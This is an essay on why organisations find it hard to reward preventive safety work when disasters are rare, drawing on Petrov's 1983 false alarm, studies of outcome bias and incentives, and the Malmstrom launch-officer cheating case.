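# How organisations reward safety work when serious incidents are rare

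## What preventive work is and why it is hard to reward

Armed forces, nuclear power companies and developers of advanced AI all have to guard against failures that are very rare and very damaging. They do this through preventive work, such as maintenance, testing, review and raising objections, which is meant to stop serious incidents from happening. A serious incident is a failure that the organisation exists to avoid or must survive, such as a reactor accident, a lost war or a catastrophic AI failure. Because these incidents are rare, managers have to decide whom to hire, promote and listen to during long periods without one, and when prevention succeeds, there is no event they can credit anyone for.

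### A false alarm in 1983

The best-known case of someone going unrewarded for preventive work is that of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellite system had formally entered service only the previous December. An alarm signalled the launch of an American missile, and within minutes the system was reporting five. The crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. But the satellite's picture showed no missile plume, ground radar had picked up nothing, and Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put his confidence in that decision at 50-50 (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Associated Press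 interview in the Los Angeles Times, 2015).

He was right that the alarm was false. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, the main American missile field in Montana and the sun were aligned at that moment. Their best guess is that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

Petrov gave his fullest account of how his superiors responded in *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), an interview for the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*. The commander of anti-missile defences came the next morning and promised to recommend him for a medal, but he never received one. A commission ordered by the defence minister reprimanded him for failing to keep the log according to regulations. Petrov thought the commission was looking for scapegoats, and that this was probably also why he got no commendation. He told the same story about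 the logbook nine years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview for the thirtieth anniversary of the incident.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. General Yury Votintsev, the commander who made the incident public after the Soviet Union collapsed, also confirmed the alarm and the commission. Petrov is the only source for the reprimand. His consistency in repeating the claim lends it some support, but it is still one man's recollection of how his employer treated him. Votintsev remembered the command taking due note of Petrov's correct actions, and published accounts disagree on whether Votintsev backed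 Petrov at the time. It is also not clear that the episode ended Petrov's career. He left the service about a year later and told Libak he left because his wife had a brain tumour.

The popular version also gets Petrov's role slightly wrong. The BBC article opens with him deciding not to report the alarm to his superiors, although later in the article he telephones army headquarters to report a malfunction. According to Podvig, the alarm appears to have gone automatically up the chain of command to the General Staff. Petrov's contribution was the assessment that followed.

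Podvig goes further and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. If they had not, he argues, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, similarly told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars.

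This disagreement shows why prevention is hard to reward. To decide what Petrov deserved, a superior would have had to judge what would have happened without him, and specialists still disagree about that four decades later. The superior would also have had to judge whether another officer would have done the same. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm, but he told Libak that it was hard to know.

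His judgement may have been less unusual than it looks. Podvig recounts that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Officers at all but one of them recognised the order as an error and ignored it, against standard procedure. Podvig does not name these officers.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Whether the 1983 alarm was a near miss depends on whose description of Soviet launch procedure one accepts. On Podvig's, it was a remote one. A quiet period is the long stretch without a serious incident before or after such an event, whether good work or luck produced it. During a quiet period, superiors can readily see routine performance, which means results they can count every month or year, such as output, deadlines, inspection scores and completed paperwork.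 Petrov's logbook is an example. An inspector can establish in minutes whether a log is complete, and a second inspector will usually agree. Neither could have assessed the judgement Petrov made that night with nearly as much confidence.

### Safety as a "dynamic non-event"

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick described safety as a "dynamic non-event". The non-event is the outcome, such as a reactor staying within its limits or aircraft not colliding. It is dynamic because conditions keep changing, and people keep the outcome steady by adjusting one thing to compensate for a change in another.

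If a cooling pump at a power station begins to run hot, an operator might notice, move the load to a second pump, call in maintenance and rearrange the evening's tests around the repair. The station then generates as much electricity that day as the day before, and its accident count stays at zero. A director who reads only the monthly figures sees no change and would naturally conclude that the plant needs little intervention and has too many operators.

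The description explains what safety requires, but not how an outsider could tell whether anyone is doing that work. A plant with idle operators and pumps in good condition produces the same steady results as one whose operators are actively keeping it safe, at least for a while.

Safety work was also easier to observe in Weick's own examples than in some others. In an interview, *Sense and Reliability* (2003), he counts nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air-traffic-control teams among the "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few failures. A carrier's crew recovers aircraft repeatedly, and sloppy work on deck tends to show quickly. People don't get that kind of daily practice with core meltdowns or major wars.

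AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a US health agency's summary of Weick's 1987 article, lists praising reliability among his proposals. That seems sensible, but it needs somebody who saw the adjustments being made. The controller in the next chair saw them, but the person who sets the budget probably did not.

### Who does the judging

An organisation can reward preventive work through hiring, through promotion and through status, and different people do the judging in each.

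Most hiring managers and panel members have never seen the candidate work, so they rely on a CV, references and what the candidate can tell them. A candidate who delivered a product on time can describe it, but one whose objection stopped a dangerous launch has to persuade strangers that an accident would have followed. That candidate may not even be free to discuss what happened, as with Petrov, who kept silent for ten years.

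Promotion starts with an appraisal by the employee's immediate superior, who may well know who noticed that a pump was running hot. In larger organisations, a board then compares the files of people its members have hardly met, and it can consider only what the superior wrote down. This favours countable results, because "completed all inspections on schedule" means the same thing to every reader, while "has excellent judgement about when to be worried" can sound like personal liking.

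Status comes from colleagues and from senior leaders. Colleagues grant respect, and they usually have the best view of who does careful work. Senior leaders grant budget, staff and access to themselves, though they are often far removed from the work. Leaders' backing matters a great deal for safety, because a reviewer whom peers admire but no executive will meet has little power to stop unsafe work.

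Apart from distance, another obstacle is that preventive work often means finding a fault in something a more senior person approved, and that person may later have a say in the reward. Petrov said that a commander who knew what he had done backed him for a medal, but it stalled somewhere higher up. According to the Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times, the most likely explanation is that a reward would have exposed the failure of the satellites.

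### Rewarding rescue and rewarding routine

People often complain that organisations reward staff who handle crises and ignore the work of preventing them. This is true of some organisations, but others have no crises to handle, and a different kind of person gets ahead there. The two problems have different causes, and fixing one can make the other worse.

The firefighting version appears where small failures are frequent. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, take their title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built a simple model of what they saw. In a factory, usable output is the product of two quantities:

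output = hours spent working × capability

Capability is output per hour worked. It builds up slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and fixing root causes, and it decays when they stop. If a manager under pressure lets the team skip maintenance, output rises at first because the team spends more hours working and capability has barely changed. Capability then erodes over months, or over years for complex processes such as product development, and output falls below its starting level. By then, few people connect the decline with the skipped maintenance.

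The manager meanwhile overestimates how well pressure works. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure from the manager, workers take two of those hours from breaks and other idle time, and quietly find the other four by dropping improvement work. The manager attributes all six hours to the pressure, overestimating its effect by a factor of three.

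In the model's next step, low capability means projects constantly run into trouble, and the people who rescue them stand out. They are promoted into senior management, where they favor others like themselves. One project leader said that the company's "culture rewards the heroes" and that this was how he had got where he was. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the rest of the model because it comes only from interviews. A count of who was promoted and why would be stronger. Still, the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require bad intentions.

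When nothing important fails for years, an organisation has no rescues to admire. Superiors still have to fill posts and rank people, so they judge them on what visibly differs between them, which is routine performance and administrative skill. A good administrator may also be excellent at prevention, but superiors don't check for this when they select people.

This second distortion is worse in one respect. People promoted for their paperwork during a quiet period may never have faced a crisis, so neither they nor their superiors know how they would perform in one. Those promoted for rescuing projects have at least shown that they can act under pressure, even if they helped to create it.

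The remedies also conflict. A company that rewards heroic fixes might reasonably want more discipline and more checks that people follow the process. Repenning and Sterman describe one firm that created "compliance managers" to do this, but they doubt that such enforcement works when staff have no time to comply. In an organisation that already promotes people for complete paperwork, the same step would add paperwork and increase the reward for being good at it.

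Petrov's reprimand is probably only partly an example of the second distortion. It fits in that he judged correctly and was reprimanded for an incomplete log. But if the commission really wanted a scapegoat, the log was a convenient charge and may not have reflected what the Soviet command valued.

Many organisations have frequent minor faults but few or no serious accidents. A nuclear plant, for example, can have pump trouble every month and no core damage in its entire history. Its managers may then promote a gifted troubleshooter into a job that mainly requires preventing an accident none of them has ever seen.

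### How rare is rare

A military may fight a major war only once in an officer's career, or not at all. Such a war tests the whole force at once, including its equipment, its doctrine and every promotion decision since the last war. Smaller conflicts are more frequent, but they test only part of the force, and the opponent may not resemble the next one.

The public remembers three accidents in commercial nuclear power, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Each tested a single plant and the people responsible for it. Operators elsewhere could study what went wrong and change their practices, which is an advantage over the military case, but they learned little from the accident about how their own staff would have coped.

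AI developers' track records cover only a few years, which is too short a period to estimate how often to expect a catastrophic failure, even with the incidents of 2026 included. These records may also be less informative than their length suggests, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a clean record with one model is weak evidence about its successor.

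## How little an incident-free record says about the people behind it

A clean record is some evidence of good work, but very little when accidents are rare even under bad management.

### Two managers and ten quiet years

A director might want to know whether a hazardous unit, such as a chemical plant, has a careful or a careless manager. Under a careful manager, the chance of a disaster would be 1 in 1,000 each year. Under a careless one, who skips maintenance and ignores bad test results, it would be 1 in 100. The director starts with no idea either way, and then ten years pass without a disaster.

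A careful manager has a 99.0% chance of getting through ten years like this (0.999 multiplied by itself ten times). A careless one has a 90.4% chance. Since both will probably have a clean record, the clean record does little to tell them apart. Statisticians measure how much it does with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the manager is careful, divided by its probability if the manager is careless. For n quiet years:

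likelihood ratio = (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

The director updates her opinion by multiplying her starting odds by this ratio. After ten years the ratio is about 1.09, so even odds become 1.09 to 1, and the probability that the manager is careful rises from 50% to about 52%.

| Quiet years | Odds in favour of "careful" | Probability of "careful" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 to 1 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 1.09 to 1 | 52.3% |
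| 30 | 1.31 to 1 | 56.7% |
| 100 | 2.47 to 1 | 71.2% |
| 254 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

It takes about 254 incident-free years to reach odds of 10 to 1 that a manager is careful rather than careless. Over that period, a careful manager would have a 78% chance of a clean record, compared with 8% for a careless one.

Even if disasters were impossible under the careful manager, the director would still need about 229 years rather than 254. For small risks, the time needed depends on the difference between the two annual risks, and here that difference can't exceed the careless manager's 1 in 100. Incident-free records become useful where careless work often causes accidents. If the annual risk were 1 in 50 under the careful manager and 1 in 5 under the careless one, about eleven years without an accident would be enough. Pump failures may be that frequent, but reactor accidents are not. Drills can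 shorten the 254 years by creating more occasions on which careful and careless staff perform differently.

The director's task would also be harder in practice than in the example, where she knows both risks exactly and each manager's habits affect the unit from the first day. In Repenning and Sterman's model, skipped maintenance does its damage only after months or years, so a careless manager may have moved on before the risk rises, and a careful successor may then have the accident. A careful manager of an old plant could also face the same 1 in 100 risk as a careless manager of a new one. Even 254 years without an accident would then tell the director only that the unit was safe, not who had made it safe.

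### The rule of three

Without assuming a particular annual risk, a director can calculate how high it could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the risk is p each year, the probability of n years in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the "rule of three", is the 95% upper bound on the annual risk after n years without an incident.

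Ten quiet years therefore rule out only annual risks above about 30%. (The exact figure is 26%, because the shortcut is rough for so few years.) It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out risks above the careless manager's 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to rule out risks above the careful manager's 1 in 1,000.

The bound is not an estimate, so it does not mean that a plant with ten clean years has a one in four chance of blowing up next year. Engineers know a good deal about a plant's risk from inspections, component tests and the history of similar designs, and the clean record adds almost nothing to that knowledge.

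A company with thirty similar units can pool their records. It gains thirty unit-years of experience every year, so it passes 254 unit-years in less than nine years. If none of the units has had a disaster by then, the pooled record is decent evidence about the company's general practice. It doesn't help the company choose among the thirty managers, because they all have the same clean record.

### Promotion on a short record

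Armed forces and large companies often move people to a new post after two or three years. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 managers, half of them careful and half careless, and after three years it refuses to promote anyone who has had a disaster. At the risks used above, this rule would exclude about 15 careless managers and one or two careful ones. About 984 would remain eligible, and 50.7% of them would be careful, compared with 50% if the organisation chose managers at random.

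*Performance Sampling in Social Matches* (James C. March and James G. March, 1978) treats a manager's record as a sample of what that manager can do. A short record is a small sample, so it can vary a lot by chance. The paper, which Farnam Street's *Promoting People In Organizations* quotes at length, describes three consequences.

In the short run, managers of identical, moderate ability will have different records, and some will look outstanding. This is the "false record effect". For example, if 100 equally able managers each have an even chance of beating an output target in any year, about twelve or thirteen will beat it three years running. Over ten years, probably none would have a perfect record. The longer managers stay in a post, the less likely a moderate one is to be promoted or pushed out by luck.

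Among managers who differ in ability, faster promotions are less likely to be justified, because the organisation has seen less of the person. This is the "hero effect". Newly promoted managers also do worse, on average, than their earlier records suggested, which March and March called the "disappointment effect". The organisation chose them partly because they had been lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to the new job. Observers may then conclude that senior jobs are harder, even if they are not.

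This account only partly fits rare disasters. When managers are judged on output, luck makes their results differ, so a board can compare them, however unreliably. Disasters are so rare that even careless managers usually have the luck to avoid one, and nearly everyone's record looks the same. The disappointment effect is also weaker. A salesman promoted after a lucky streak will probably have ordinary results within a year or two, which gives his superiors a chance to notice. But a careless plant manager promoted on a clean record will probably have another clean record, so nothing prompts the board to reconsider how it chose him.

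Farnam Street argues that the difficulty of the job matters as well as sample size. A manager with an uneven record in a tough post may be better than one with a smooth record in an easy post, and an organisation that ignores this discourages people from taking difficult assignments. The same applies to preventive work, where taking over a plant with years of overdue maintenance is a bad career move if the board judges managers only by whether anything went wrong.

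Some evidence suggests that boards make this mistake. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) combined archival data with experiments on experienced professionals. Candidates who had benefited from favourable situations were more likely to be admitted or promoted than equally skilled candidates who had not. The professionals took good results as a sign of ability without discounting them for how easy they had been to achieve.

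### How evaluators treat a lucky escape

A period without serious incidents usually includes some near misses, and these should be more useful to an evaluator than the absence of incidents. If near misses, like disasters, are ten times more frequent under the careless manager than under the careful one, then a single near miss is as strong a sign of carelessness as a disaster, and an evaluator who knows about it has that evidence without waiting for a disaster.

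In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions ended in mission success, a near miss or failure. They gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the one who had a near miss, but significantly different ratings to the one who failed. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that when organisations don't hold managers accountable for near misses, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn.

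Participants rated a manager in a written scenario, and a real promotion board would have other information. But the result is harder to dismiss because the participants included NASA staff, who worked in an organisation that had lost two space shuttles and made the same mistake on this task as students did.

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. In one experiment, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone read the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

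Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after near misses but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This does not fit well with the explanation that participants were reasonably treating survival as a little evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association, while people estimate probability by following rules, so one can change without the other. If so, asking a manager for an updated risk figure might not reveal that the manager has become bolder.

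The effect is not universal. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action, using hazards such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People make riskier decisions when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Tinsley and colleagues define near misses more narrowly than many safety managers do, as good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. The experiments therefore don't show how evaluators would treat an operator who caught a fault in time.

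### Judging decisions by their results

Dillon and Tinsley's participants showed a form of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of how good it was when made. This bias is hard to demonstrate because outcomes can be fair evidence. If a patient dies, for example, the surgeon may have ignored a known risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, dealt with this by giving evaluators everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities, so that the outcome added no evidence about the quality of the decision.

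In their first experiment, twenty students read about a man with heart disease. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

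Twenty students is a tiny sample, but larger studies have found the same result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions in advance and repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, as a real evaluator would. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, the averages were 1.66 and 0.88. That dataset's version of the question appears to have given the successful operation an 8% risk of death and the failed one a 2% risk, which would mean that people rated the safer decision lower.

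The two main studies differ on whether people think they should judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said that the outcome should not count, but those seven still showed the bias. In Aiyer and colleagues' larger replication, only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too. Most of the rest thought it should count. An organisation that wants its boards to judge decisions on their merits may therefore find that some members disagree with the principle and others accept it but fail to apply it.

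Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to what a promotion board does. Participants predicted a physician's future competence on a 100-point scale, as if for patients choosing a doctor. The instructions made clear that hospital staff carried out the procedures and that the physician had no control over which staff did so. Among the 25 people who agreed that the outcome was irrelevant to competence, a good outcome still raised the rating by 3.4 points on average. The effect was small, and in 62% of the comparisons people gave the same score for both outcomes. It might still decide which of two otherwise similar candidates is promoted.

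The effect was easier to see when participants decided whether to delegate. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In two versions of the story, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. Switching decks was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but less so after a red one. So the classmate who lost had decided better than the one who won. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. About half of the students did not change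 their minds in either case.

Another experiment had 40 people rate decisions about simple gambles. In one, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. People gave more credit for caution when they knew it had avoided a loss. Someone who pays for maintenance makes the same kind of choice, giving up some output for certainty, but superiors seldom find out what would have happened without the maintenance.

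Experience and high stakes don't seem to remove the bias. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win. This held even for narrow losses, which carry no information about how effective the team is, and for losses that were expected or had causes outside the team's control. An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern among professional football coaches. The coaches were revising their own plans, so this is only indirect evidence about how people judge others. Some may also have changed strategy to satisfy owners and fans, in which case the bias could lie with the people judging the coach. However, Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among more senior people, so it may affect promotion boards less.

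### What an accident adds

Outcomes should still count sometimes. In the two-manager example, a disaster is ten times as likely under the careless manager in any given year. A single disaster therefore moves the director from even odds to 10 to 1 that the manager is careless. It would take 254 quiet years to move the odds as far in the other direction.

Baron and Hershey accept that an evaluator who knows only the outcome can reasonably suspect at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. Outcomes are also more useful when the people being evaluated have a reason to hide what they knew, as a plant manager facing dismissal does.

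A disaster is ten times as likely under a careless manager as under a careful one, but the chance that a manager who had one was careless also depends on how common careless managers are. Suppose an organisation selects its people well, and only one in twenty of its 20,000 managers is careless. The 1,000 careless managers would have about 10 disasters in a year, and the 19,000 careful ones about 19. If the organisation dismissed every manager who had a disaster, nearly two-thirds of those dismissed would be careful, and that share would be even larger if it were better at choosing careful people. It would also keep about 990 of the 1,000 careless managers, because nothing went wrong for them that year.

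There is still an argument for punishing by results. Baron and Hershey note that it generally makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and the severity of the consequences is a clue to how negligent they were. A firm rule may also set a clearer precedent for others. But when disasters are rare, the threat of punishment is remote, since the careless manager escapes it in 99 years out of 100. Pay contracts meant to cover rare losses have the same problem. Even where such a rule deters people, it is a poor way to find out who is careful.

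Judging the people behind a record requires looking at their decisions. Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, it may help to reanalyse it from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. In the example, an investigator could check whether the manager had skipped maintenance or ignored test results, and could do so just as well at a unit that had no incident. Organisations seldom investigate such units. Baron and Hershey observe that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well.

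## How measurable routine work displaces prevention in appraisals

A promotion board seldom has time to examine how each manager made decisions, so it relies on figures for routine performance. Employees learn that the board uses these figures and shift their effort towards improving them.

### When two tasks compete for the same hours

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward measured results. In the simplest case, an employee puts effort t into a single task, and the employer observes t plus a random error with variance σ². The employer pays a fixed salary plus a share b of the measured result. Effort costs the employee the equivalent of ½·c·t² in pay, where c sets how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. The employee also dislikes uncertain pay, which makes the contract worth ½·r·b²·σ² less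 to him, where r is the strength of that dislike.

He works until another unit of effort costs him as much as it earns, which happens at t = b/c. A larger share therefore buys more effort, but it also makes his pay depend more on luck. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the two of them together gain

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½·r·b²·σ²

and this is largest when

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

If r·c = 1, the best share is 0.8 for an accurate measure with a variance of 0.25, and 0.04 for a very noisy one with a variance of 24. A power station's monthly output resembles the accurate measure, while its record of serious incidents is more like the noisy one, because it is hard to tell a careful manager from a careless one even after ten years without a serious incident.

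This might suggest rewarding output generously, rewarding prevention hardly at all, and trusting staff to do both. But an hour spent checking a pump is an hour not spent on output, so a generous reward for output raises the price of prevention to the employee. For an employer who cannot measure prevention at all, a symmetrical version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task formula gives the best reward for output as

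b = (1 − k·p)/(1 + r·c·σ²·(1 − k²))

Here k is how strongly the tasks compete, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost interchangeable), and p is the value of a unit of preventive effort compared with a unit of effort on output. When k is 0, the formula is the same as the one-task formula. With the accurate measure of output, raising k to 0.5 lowers the best share from 0.8 to 0.42 if the two kinds of effort are equally valuable. If preventive effort is twice as valuable, the best share is zero, even though the employer wants output and can measure it well.

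The formula assumes that people do some preventive work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend this assumption by arguing that employees may enjoy working up to a point. They also analyse a case in which the employee has no preference about how he divides his hours between the two tasks. Any reward for output, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on it. On a fixed salary, he works for as long as he finds it agreeable and follows instructions about how to divide his time. If output is worthless when the unmeasured task goes undone, a fixed salary is better even when the employee is indifferent to risk.

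Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this analysis to maintenance, considering employees who work with firm-owned equipment whose condition is hard to value. The firm does best to keep rewards for output weak, because otherwise staff will run the equipment down. As evidence, they point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. That pattern is consistent with the model, but it has other possible explanations, and the example does not involve preventing disasters.

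They also find that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a second, so that a strong reward in the first cannot draw effort away from the second. This is an argument for a separate safety function on fixed pay. The separation can only be partial, though, because the operator who notices that a pump is running hot is usually the same person who is producing the electricity.

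### Promoting the best performer

People on a fixed salary can still have strong incentives. Armed forces pay officers by rank, without a bonus formula, but promotion brings money, status and sometimes an escape from unpleasant duties. If a board decides promotions on a measured result, officers have good reason to concentrate on that result. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so applying it to whole careers extends it beyond the periods they had in mind.

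*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2018) provides direct evidence on promotion in sales, where the results of both workers and managers are unusually easy to measure. The data come from a company whose software calculates sales commissions, and cover 53,035 sales workers at 214 US firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,531 became managers. The "Peter principle" holds, in its extreme form, that firms promote competent people until they become incompetent managers.

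Benson and colleagues measured workers by the dollar value of their sales. They measured managers by the improvement in their subordinates' sales, after adjusting for differences between subordinates and for each firm's performance that month. Doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by 14.3%, for example from 3% to about 3.4%. Among workers who became managers, however, doubling earlier sales was associated with a 7.5% decline in each subordinate's sales.

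Some of that decline could reflect who gets chosen, since a mediocre seller is probably promoted only when superiors have noticed some other strength. To correct for this, Benson and colleagues used changes in how many managers each firm and industry was promoting, which affect a worker's chances without changing anyone's ability. The negative relationship remained strong. The firms' records also contained a better predictor of managerial quality. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues made better managers, but this did not consistently help them get promoted. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting people purely for managerial quality would have raised that quality by 30%.

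Promoting on sales may not have been a mistake. The hope of promotion motivates many people who never become managers, and basing promotions on a verifiable number limits favouritism. Firms gave sales less weight where managers led larger teams and where commissions already rewarded selling, which suggests that they understood the trade-off. If firms had rewarded collaboration instead, workers might have shared credit merely to look collaborative, which would have made collaboration a less reliable measure.

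These percentages shouldn't be applied to safety posts. Skill at selling may interfere with managing for reasons specific to sales, and officers with excellent inspection scores may be no worse than others at prevention. But sales firms can see the damage a poor manager does. In safety posts that damage may stay hidden for years, and in armed forces it may stay hidden until a war forces them to replace commanders promoted in peacetime. If firms accept a large loss they can measure, an organisation that can't see its loss has even less reason to change how it promotes.

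### When safety work becomes paperwork

This displacement also affects staff whose whole job is safety. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is managing safety, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. Filling in a risk assessment for a machine is safety work, but it improves the safety of work only if it makes the machine less likely to injure someone. They argue that because prevention is extremely difficult to demonstrate, evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of prevention.

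Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated work proves it to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace itself. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, objects that safety is about helping people to tackle risk, not about any of these. The objection is fair in the case of a supervisor who talks an operator through a difficult decision, because that help doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Such help is also harder to measure, because a conversation leaves even less of a trace than a new guard rail.

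For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied how safety staff spend their time by interviewing 12 mid-level and senior professionals every month for six months. A researcher also observed work in the field for more than 240 hours. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The study found an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers.

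Twelve people are too few to represent a profession, and they focused on workplace injuries, which are far more common than the serious incidents discussed here. Engineers and maintenance crews may also have done the physical work that the safety professionals did not. Even so, anyone appraising these professionals could have counted plenty of completed tasks but would have learned little about risk.

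Sidney Dekker, one of the study's three authors, had criticised the bureaucratisation of safety several years earlier. In a New Zealand master's thesis, *Perceptions on Workplace Safety*, Griffin (2021) cites him in describing the traditional approach as one of compliance and bureaucracy, and notes that the country's work-related deaths had not fallen in a decade. That is weak evidence against paperwork, though, because it doesn't show how many people would have died without the paperwork.

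Records and checklists prevent accidents. The night shift can read in a maintenance log which pump ran hot, and a tired operator with a checklist is less likely to forget a step. Rae and Provan accept that safety work may contribute to safety. They add that organisations need it whether or not it does, because without it they could not convince outsiders that they were doing enough and could not carry on their business.

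The American nuclear forces are an example of too little checking. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them across the country. Retired General Larry Welch led an inquiry for the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. He told senators that inspections had become "too thin" in scope to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. The Air Force responded with many more inspections. Welch later helped to lead the independent review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014), which credits those inspections with significantly improving broken processes. By then, though, the reviewers thought there was far too much inspection.

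### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana sit on alert in underground control centres, ready to fire missiles that they hope never to use. They can't show in practice how well they would carry out a launch order, but they can show their test scores.

Each month, every officer completed three written tests of about 30 questions each and a simulator session. The pass mark was 90%. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing on the affair, however, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases scores had been the only factor separating those who won promotion from those who didn't. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said that crew members felt pressure to score 100% on every test.

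Good scores also offered a way out of the job. Many officers tried to become instructors, which required perfect test scores, NPR's Tom Bowman reported (WFAE, 2014). According to the independent review, an instructor did two alert tours a month instead of eight. The missile force had too few later posts for everyone who wanted to stay, so small differences between officers could matter a lot.

The tests were poorly suited to that purpose. If questions are independent, an honest officer who knows 99% of the answers will pass almost every 30-question test. He has a 74% chance of a perfect score on one test, but only about a 40% chance of three perfect scores in a month, and about one chance in 50,000 of a perfect year. Even an officer who knows 99.9% of the answers has only one chance in three of a perfect year. Anyone who needed a perfect record therefore had a strong reason to get help.

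Investigators looking into possible drug offences discovered the cheating when they found test material on officers' phones. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that 34 officers were under suspicion (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). By late March the number had reached 100, in a wing with roughly 200 launch officers. Messages showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators called the four officers at the centre of it "the librarians", according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014).

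The commander's investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for it but did not get it | 3 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

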